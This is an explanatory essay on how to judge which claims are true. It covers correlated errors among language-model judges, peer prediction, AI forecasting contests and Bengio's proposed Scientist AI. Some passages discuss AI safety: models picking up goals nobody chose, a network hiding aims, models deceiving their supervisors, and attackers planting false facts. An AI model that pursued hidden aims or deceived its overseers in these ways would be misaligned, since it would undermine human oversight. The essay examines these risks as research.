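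The ratings gave useful information that popularity did not. Of 15 gossip websites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, Google's measure of how much other pages link to a page, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. A method like this suits facts with a definite answer that many pages state, such as a birthplace. It is little help with a new claim that appears on only one page.

### Eleven judges or one

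The hope behind all these methods is that errors cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that they do under certain conditions. If each of *n* judges (an odd number) is independently right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*. With 11 judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 92 per cent of the time. More judges bring it as close to 100 per cent as anyone likes.

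By the same formula, a majority is less accurate than its members if each is wrong more often than right. If each of 11 judges is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 25 per cent of the time. If the 11 judges are each right 70 per cent of the time but are copies of one another, they always vote together, so the majority is also right 70 per cent of the time.

Real judges fall somewhere in between. Suppose a shared blind spot makes all 11 judges wrong on 20 per cent of questions, and on the rest each judge is independently right 87.5 per cent of the time. Each is right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 80 per cent of the time, and adding a thousand judges with the same blind spot wouldn't help. A unanimous verdict is right slightly less than half the time, because the judges all agree on every blind-spot question but on only 23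 per cent of the others.

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the models had erred independently, the majority should have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some questions being harder than others. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model scored 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have been expected to produce fewer than one such question.

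Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. For the nine models *φ* was 0.391, so they were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. One method Kohli tried, which Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates each voter's reliability from the pattern of votes, much as truth discovery rates websites. The best method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's real accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains why such estimates fail. They typically assume that voters err independently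 once the right answer is fixed, and shared errors violate that assumption.

These results may overstate the models' shared errors. The "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. If nine models agreed on a defensible minority reading, the study would count all nine as wrong. Even so, a unanimous panel was right 90.9% of the time, so agreement among these models was still some evidence that an answer was right.

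The pattern appears in larger studies too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on a 71-model leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

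Models can easily choose the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The questions also come from MMLU, an exam-style test, and Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. When the answer key is wrong, two accurate models that both find the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. This probably explains part of the finding about accurate models, though it is unlikely to explain all of it.

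Correlated errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of the questions in its test, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

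### Rewarding answers by other answers

Voting combines answers without trying to improve them. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, is meant to get better answers. It pays each person according to how well their answer predicts someone else's, so nobody needs to know which answers are right.

Suppose two inspectors visit restaurants, half of which are clean, and each inspector judges correctly 80 per cent of the time. If one inspector finds a kitchen clean, the probability that the other finds it clean is 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the first finds it dirty, the probability that the other finds it clean is 0.32. The organiser uses each inspector's report to choose one of these two probabilities as a forecast of the other's report, then pays the inspector 1 minus the forecast's squared error.

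If the other inspector is honest, an inspector who finds a clean kitchen earns 0.78 on average for saying so and 0.65 for lying. Honesty therefore earns more, without a third inspection to check the reports. But if both inspectors agree to call every kitchen clean without looking, each earns 0.90, because the scheme rewards predictable reports and a shared lie can be easier to predict than the truth. Later versions compare answers across many questions to make such collusion less profitable.

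Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks people for two things, their own answer and a guess at how many others will give each answer. A person earns points for accurate guesses and also for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The points for the answer are

log (actual share of the answer ÷ predicted share)

where the predicted share is an average of everyone's guesses (a geometric mean, to be exact).

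Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65 per cent wrongly say yes. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong, so they predict a lot of yes votes, as do the people who get it wrong. If the average prediction is 75 per cent yes and 25 per cent no, then "no" is more popular than predicted. With natural logarithms, "no" scores log(35/25), or 0.34, and "yes" scores −0.14, so the correct answer wins despite being in the minority.

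This method can beat a majority vote when the people who know the answer also know what everyone else thinks. But it rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and a false answer can be one of them. If 10 per cent of people think the moon landings were a hoax and the average prediction is 5 per cent, "hoax" scores log 2, or 0.69, and the true answer scores slightly below zero.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. It scores one model's answer by how much the answer helps a second model predict what a third will answer. The paper reports that the method works with only weak supervision and resists deception by strong models. This could be useful where people can't check the answers. But two models that learned the same myth can help predict each other, so shared errors are the hardest for this method to find.

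### Forecasts that come true or don't

Forecasts can be checked against events, without relying on another forecaster's judgment. After an election or an interest rate decision, everyone can see who was right. If the tester asks for the forecast before the event, the system can't have memorised the answer.

Forecasting is therefore one of the best tests of whether an AI system can judge claims that nobody has yet sorted. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) on questions about data series, such as share prices, and on market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.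 The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above them on the market questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the humans worked mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. The institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and planned to collect new ones in the autumn.

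The more interesting objection is that a system may be copying market prices. ForecastBench had shown models the current market price on some questions, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with those prices. A system that repeats the market price can score well, because market prices are good forecasts, but its forecasts are then no more useful than the price, and it has nothing to repeat on questions that no market covers. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in this argument, and the GPT-4.5 result doesn't show how Cassi's system works.

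Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between bots and people who are still competing. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that its ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question that summer. If the two sides were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (*p* = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the 2026 contest, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually.

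Pooling more bots lowered the score. A team of all 274 scored 12 points below the professionals. This makes sense if most of the bots were weaker ones that made similar mistakes instead of adding independent information.

### Claims that never resolve

A good record on these questions doesn't guarantee a good record on others, because contest organisers choose questions that somebody will be able to settle, usually within months.

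Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked a forecasting system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a probability of 7%. To check this, he asked a rival system, which gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, who gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because all three could read the same articles about failed vaccines, and the jury theorem assumes independent judgments. Even the outcome in 2040 will tell us little, since someone who said 7% and someone who said 30% would both have expected the rate not to halve.

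Policy questions are harder because they are usually conditional. A government might want to know, for example, how raising the minimum wage would affect employment. If it decides against the rise, nobody can check the forecast. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They have probably improved since, but nobody has published a good measurement.

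Even a conditional forecast that resolves may not answer the causal question people care about. Suppose governments tend to raise the minimum wage late in a boom, just before employment would have fallen anyway. A system could perfectly forecast the fall in employment after a wage rise without any evidence about whether the rise caused it.

Alexander describes a way round this, in which a system makes separate forecasts for every combination of the other relevant factors, then compares cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human forecaster but not for a computer. The method works only if those factors include the one that was really responsible, and nobody can rerun a year in the real world to check. The institute is therefore testing causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved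 game, change one decision and see what happens. This approach is sensible, though a labour market is far more complex than a game.

Skilled forecasters can also do badly on questions that do resolve, if the subject is unusual. They have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the famous Millennium Problems in mathematics within the year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came in November. One miss is weak evidence, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but Alexander cites a long list of similar misses.

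Even when a claim will never be settled, a tester can check a forecaster's probabilities for contradictions, such as a 70 per cent chance for "raising the minimum wage reduced employment" and a 60 per cent chance for its negation. But a forecaster can be consistent and still be wrong, as can a probe trained without labels.

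## Can an AI be trained to keep what is true apart from what is said?

In ordinary pretraining, "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round" are both just text to predict. Yoshua Bengio wants developers to mark the difference between facts and assertions before training begins. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025, is developing a system called the Scientist AI. If a web page contained the sentence "the Earth is flat", the system would learn that somebody wrote it, and would then have to estimate how likely it is to be true.

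Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the design in mathematical detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their main concern is safety, because they think models trained to imitate and please people can pick up goals that nobody chose. But their predictor would also sort true claims from false ones across a very wide domain, since it would take any definite claim and return the probability that it is true.

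### Two kinds of record

The first step is to convert the training text into records, which Bengio and colleagues call epistemic contextualization. (Bengio used the name "truthification" for it in 2025.) Each record takes one of two forms:

- A communication act records that a named source made a statement, along with where and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards.
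- A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody has run, or a proven statement.

Nearly all text is converted into communication acts, including the claims in scientific papers. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, point out that even when a statement is false, it is true that somebody made it. Ptolemy was wrong that the Sun goes round the Earth, but he did write it. The conversion also handles sentences that aren't claims, such as "Hello!", which becomes "Yoshua said 'Hello!'", a statement that is either true or false.

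The system also uses the factual form for hypotheses, whose truth it has to infer. A user can therefore enter "the Earth is flat" in factual form to ask whether that is true, or "this author wrote that the Earth is flat" to ask whether the author wrote it. Bengio complains that current chatbots only answer the second kind of question, by producing what some person might say.

### From a thousand pages to one probability

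The system's target is called the Bayesian posterior:

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

Here *y* is the claim, *x* is any context the user supplies, and *D*ₙ is the full set of *n* records. The prior, *P*₀, assigns probabilities to possible causal explanations of the world before any records are seen. These explanations are written as programs, and shorter programs get higher probability. The posterior, *P*ₙ, is those probabilities updated on the records. The predictor, *Q*, is a neural network trained to approximate *P*ₙ.

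By Bayes' rule, an explanation's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the records. Suppose the records include 1,000 web pages claiming that the Earth is flat, along with measured sunset times from many cities. The table compares three explanations, using invented numbers:

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the pages | Chance of the measurements | Product |
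|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is flat, and the writers noticed | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.00000005 |
| The Earth is round, and the writers share a false belief | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| The Earth is round, and 1,000 writers made the same mistake separately | 0.45 | Almost 0 | 0.5 | Almost 0 |

Dividing the first product by the total gives a probability of about 1 in 50,000 that the Earth is flat. An ideal system would return that probability, 0.002%, if a user entered "the Earth is flat" in factual form. It would return nearly 100% if the user asked whether a particular one of those pages makes the claim.

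Another thousand pages would barely change the first answer, because people who share a false belief about the Earth's shape will keep writing about it regardless of the true shape. In ordinary pretraining, however, every extra page makes the problem worse, as Fornasiere and colleagues note. Truth-discovery algorithms have a similar weakness when websites copy one another. The Scientist AI could avoid this by working out that the sites had copied.

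Fornasiere and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that each such page only improves the model's understanding of the people who make the claim. Testimony has to count as some evidence about the world, or the system could learn almost no history. The system can use the details about each source to decide how much to trust it. If a newspaper's claims usually agree with the measurements, the system can give more weight to the newspaper's claims about things nobody measured.

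### The hidden variable and the explainer

Most subjects have few factual records, so the system might never learn to use the factual form for them. To address this, Bengio and colleagues require the system to include "X is true" among the hidden variables it uses to explain any record stating that somebody claimed X. Hidden variables are statements whose truth the system doesn't observe.

The system gives a written claim a probability and uses it to help predict what people wrote, without having to accept the claim. For a flat-Earth page, the probability that the Earth is flat must also fit sunset times, shipping routes and everything else in the records. Training adjusts that probability to fit all the records together as well as possible.

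A component called the explainer proposes further hidden variables, such as "the author is joking". The predictor gives each one a probability and averages over the possibilities:

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *Q*(*z* | *x*) *Q*(*y* | *x*, *z*), summed over the possible values of *z*

Suppose a user asks whether the author of a flat-Earth page believes what it says. The predictor estimates a 30 per cent chance that the page is a joke. It gives a 5 per cent chance that the author believes the claim if the page is a joke and 95 per cent if it isn't. The overall probability that the author believes the claim is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.95, or 68 per cent. Whether the page is a joke is only one hidden variable, and there are too many to sum over them all, so the explainer samples a few that seem relevant.

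The predictor can also answer directly, without the explainer. A direct answer of 90 per cent would contradict its own reasoning, which the training objective is supposed to penalise. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether today's leading models are already consistent in this way without being trained for it. If a model isn't, its answer depends on how someone breaks the question down. Earlier studies found that language models violate even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1.

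### Declining to answer

The system mostly expresses ignorance through its probabilities. A user who wants a verdict can set two thresholds, for example treating claims above 95 per cent as true, those below 5 per cent as false, and the rest as unknown.

The system can also withhold an answer. Before an answer is released, a separate layer of software uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with staying silent. If the increase reaches a set limit, the user gets no answer. The system can therefore withhold an answer however certain it is, for example when the question is how to make a bomb.

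In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) hopes for a system that may not report everything it has learned but can be trusted whenever it is highly confident. The formal version is called epistemic caution. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, the predictor fails if it gives a claim a probability above 95 per cent when the posterior is below 90 per cent, or a probability below 5 per cent when the posterior is above 10 per cent.

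Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues, but the proof assumes that the predictor gets closer and closer to the posterior on almost all the questions users ask. The conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption, because a predictor close to the posterior can't be much more confident than the posterior is. In practice, the result depends on whether real training would bring the predictor that close.

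### What the argument takes for granted

Bengio and colleagues are careful to separate what they prove from what they argue. They use "theorem" and "proposition" for results that follow from their definitions, and "claim", "argument" and "assumption" for the rest. Their conclusion that the system would be accurate is a claim. It depends on several conditions:

- At least one correct explanation of the world is among those the prior covers. (Gold's learner needed the same thing, since it could only identify a world on its list.)
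- The records reveal more and more about how the world works as they accumulate, and nobody has selected them to mislead.
- The best explanations of what people say usually involve facts about the world.
- Sentences in factual form keep their ordinary meaning.
- Training brings the predictor close to the posterior.

The third condition is plausible in many cases. If a chemical is poisonous, that single fact explains laboratory reports, warning labels and news stories in a dozen languages. An explanation based only on what people say would have to account for each separately.

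But a shared belief can sometimes explain people's writing better than the truth does. "Most people believe that humans use 10% of their brains" predicts popular writing on the subject very well, whether or not the belief is true. The Scientist AI could include both the belief and the fact as hidden variables, but it would then need other evidence, such as brain scans, to get the fact right.

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the harm check in place, would raise the odds of some chosen harm above a set limit. They prove that the chance is at most *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained networks with similar loss, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance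 would be at most one in a million. The proof is a few lines of algebra. The conclusion depends on both numbers being small, and nobody can calculate either directly. The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and the argument for a small *C* is that training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. The theorem uses the posterior's estimates of harm and doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

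### Moral claims

One objection is that the conversion must take sides on whether moral claims can be true. Bengio and colleagues reply that philosophers of every school can accept a record such as "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'", because A either said it or did not. They add that the system is not guaranteed to arrive at moral truth, and that their accuracy argument covers only claims with a definite truth value.

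This works for the records but not for the hidden variables. If "torture is wrong" is a claim, the rule requires the system to assign a probability that it is true. If it only expresses an attitude, it should be treated like "Red is the best color", which Bengio and colleagues would turn into a statement about the speaker's preferences. Whoever writes the conversion software has to choose between these two treatments.

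### Subjects with few verified facts

Rob Wiblin raised a more practical doubt when he interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours. A system that learned what facts are from mathematics and the hard sciences might not apply the idea well to psychology or geopolitics.

Bengio expects the failure to be harmless. If the records contain too little information about a subject, the system should return probabilities far from 0 and 1. He also told 80,000 Hours that the verified facts mainly teach the system the factual form, so that people can later use that form to ask about other things. The particular theorems the system has seen make little difference to a question about psychology.

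The flat-Earth table suggests that failure could be more harmful than this. Without the measurements, the products for the first two explanations are 0.05 and 0.005, so the system would be 91 per cent confident that the Earth is flat. With a prior of 0.45 for a shared false belief and 0.05 for separate mistakes, the figure would be 53 per cent. Both are correct posteriors for the same thousand pages. When testimony is the only evidence, the result depends heavily on the prior probabilities given to the different ways people come to be wrong, and a high probability doesn't show that the evidence was good.

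Real records include people contradicting each other, and a system trained on millions of settled disputes might learn a lot about which sorts of people and claims to trust. But it would learn this mostly from disputes that somebody could settle.

Wiblin also questioned whether the flat-Earth example shows an advantage over current models, which mostly reject conspiracy theories already. Bengio agreed that they do, as long as they aren't playing the part of a believer. He thinks the advantage would show up with mistakes and prejudices that most people share, which current models tend to repeat. An advantage there would be much more useful, but those are also the cases where the records contain the least dissent.

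Another danger is that the factual form could change its meaning. In psychology, "X is true" might come to mean "a careful person would conclude X", as it did for the human simulator in the diamond example. Bengio and colleagues argue that a wrong meaning would not fit every paraphrase, translation, contradiction and measurement involving the same sentence, but Bengio conceded in his 2025 talk that he couldn't completely rule out such a change. The team suggests testing for it by asking about the same claim in both forms, in different words and in different languages. Those tests would catch a meaning that varied with the wording, but a system could pass them by always reporting what a careful person would conclude.

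### Calculations nobody can finish

No computer can calculate the exact posterior, because it would have to weigh every possible explanation of everything in the records. Bengio and colleagues reply that their accuracy results describe what happens as data and computing power grow, and that users should leave a safety margin in the meantime. For example, if the predictor is always within 3 percentage points of the posterior, someone who needs a posterior of at least 90 per cent should require a prediction of at least 93 per cent.

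Using such a margin requires knowing how large the error is, and the team leaves measuring it to future work. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he has a method for training the system to estimate its own error. That would be useful, but the estimates would also need checking, preferably on claims whose posterior can be calculated another way.

### Beliefs the system can't put into words

The network might also represent something it never expresses as a sentence, which is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues reply that their hidden variables are sentences in ordinary language, so people can ask about them directly. The explainer's reasons also help determine the answer, and training should penalise reasons that don't support it.

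They acknowledge that this is only a partial solution. For safety, they argue that a network with secret aims would have to make many coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare and penalized in training. This argument doesn't help much with accuracy. If the network had detected signs of a drug's side effect but couldn't express them in words, a doctor could get a badly wrong answer from a single, uncoordinated error.

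### Who decides what counts as a fact?

At Bengio's 2025 talk, an audience member asked what would stop an attacker who knew about the conversion from planting false facts. Bengio answered that anything doubtful is recorded as a statement found on a particular website on a particular date, so a planted page is evidence only that somebody published it. This is a good defence against bad web pages, but Bengio and colleagues accept that it doesn't rule out attacks on the conversion software itself.

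That software does the initial sorting of facts from assertions, and it doesn't yet exist in finished form. Bengio and colleagues list what it must do but give no algorithm. They say the software should treat material as a communication act unless the material is a measurement, a computed result or a proof. This caution reduces the number of falsehoods recorded as facts, but it also leaves fewer facts.

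Even so, the line between fact and hypothesis is hard to draw. One of the team's own examples of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun". Astronomers inferred that from many measurements rather than measuring it directly, so by the team's definition it should be a hypothesis with a probability very close to 1. If a converter in 1543 had also accepted what everyone considered established, it would have recorded as a fact that the Sun orbits the Earth.

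The ideal system could never correct that mistake from later observations, because the posterior assigns a probability of 1 to every claim recorded as fact. In the flat-Earth example, recording "the Earth is flat" as a fact would eliminate both explanations in which the Earth is round. Somebody would have to find the bad record, remove it and train the system again.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he is pretty sure a small percentage of errors wouldn't make much difference. He may be right about average accuracy, because a real network only approximates the posterior and might not reproduce an isolated error. But that offers little reassurance about the misrecorded claims themselves, or about errors that are all biased in the same direction.

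Proofs and programs are safer sources, but not perfect ones. In July 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel allowed a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture to pass. A converter that treated Lean's acceptance as proof would have recorded the conjecture as false.

The obvious remedy is to record only what was observed. "This version of Lean accepted this file" stays true even if Lean has a bug, and "this thermometer read 21.3 degrees at noon" stays true even if the thermometer is faulty. The system can then treat the theorem or the temperature as a hypothesis. Bengio leans toward this approach for scientific data, which he thinks may need its own form because instruments are noisy and experimenters occasionally cheat. If the verified facts mainly serve to teach the system a form of words, developers lose little by leaving out doubtful ones.

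Developers in a hurry may be less strict. Wiblin suggested a quick prototype in which language models label who said what and pick out the verified facts, with some human oversight, starting with things 99.9% of people would accept. Bengio said that was exactly the plan. This approach seems fine for a prototype, since nearly everything on such a list would be true. But it makes agreement the test of truth, so a mistake everybody shares would be recorded as a fact.

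### An honest answer can still be wrong

Even if the conversion and the training both worked perfectly, the system would report the posterior, which is the best estimate the prior and the records support. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate can be wrong if there are too few data or the prior is bad. More computing power would not correct such an error, because it only brings the predictor closer to the posterior. Reducing the error requires better records or a better prior.

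A perfect Scientist AI trained on the records of 1543 might well have doubted Copernicus, as careful people did at the time. In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's system doesn't allow. A new version trained on that observation as well would have given a very different answer.

If nobody recorded a stranger's birthday, the system could only spread its probability over every date, which is still much better than confidently naming one. It could also help with invented citations. If library catalogues list nearly every published paper and none of them lists a cited paper, the posterior probability that the paper exists should be low, however plausible its title sounds.

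### Experiments so far

The July paper contains no experiments. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero plans to train small models (fewer than about 10 billion parameters) from scratch and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. The team also wants to take a larger existing model and continue its training on converted records. Continuing to train an existing model is far cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees no longer apply, because they require starting from a random network.

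Bengio said that in early work, most openly available models did worse on standard tests after his team fine-tuned them even slightly, on any data. He suspects that their developers had trained them too closely to those tests. If so, a drop in a converted model's score wouldn't show that the new method had made it less capable.

Since then, Nvidia has donated computing resources to LawZero to train and evaluate the system's core components (LawZero, 2026). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a largely promotional article from November.

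Researchers could test the method on claims that most people once got wrong and that a later measurement settled, such as the old belief that stress causes most stomach ulcers. They could train a small Scientist AI and an ordinary model only on text from before the discovery, then ask both about the claim. If the method works as intended, the Scientist AI should be noticeably less confident than the ordinary model in the common mistake, without losing confidence in common beliefs that turned out to be right.
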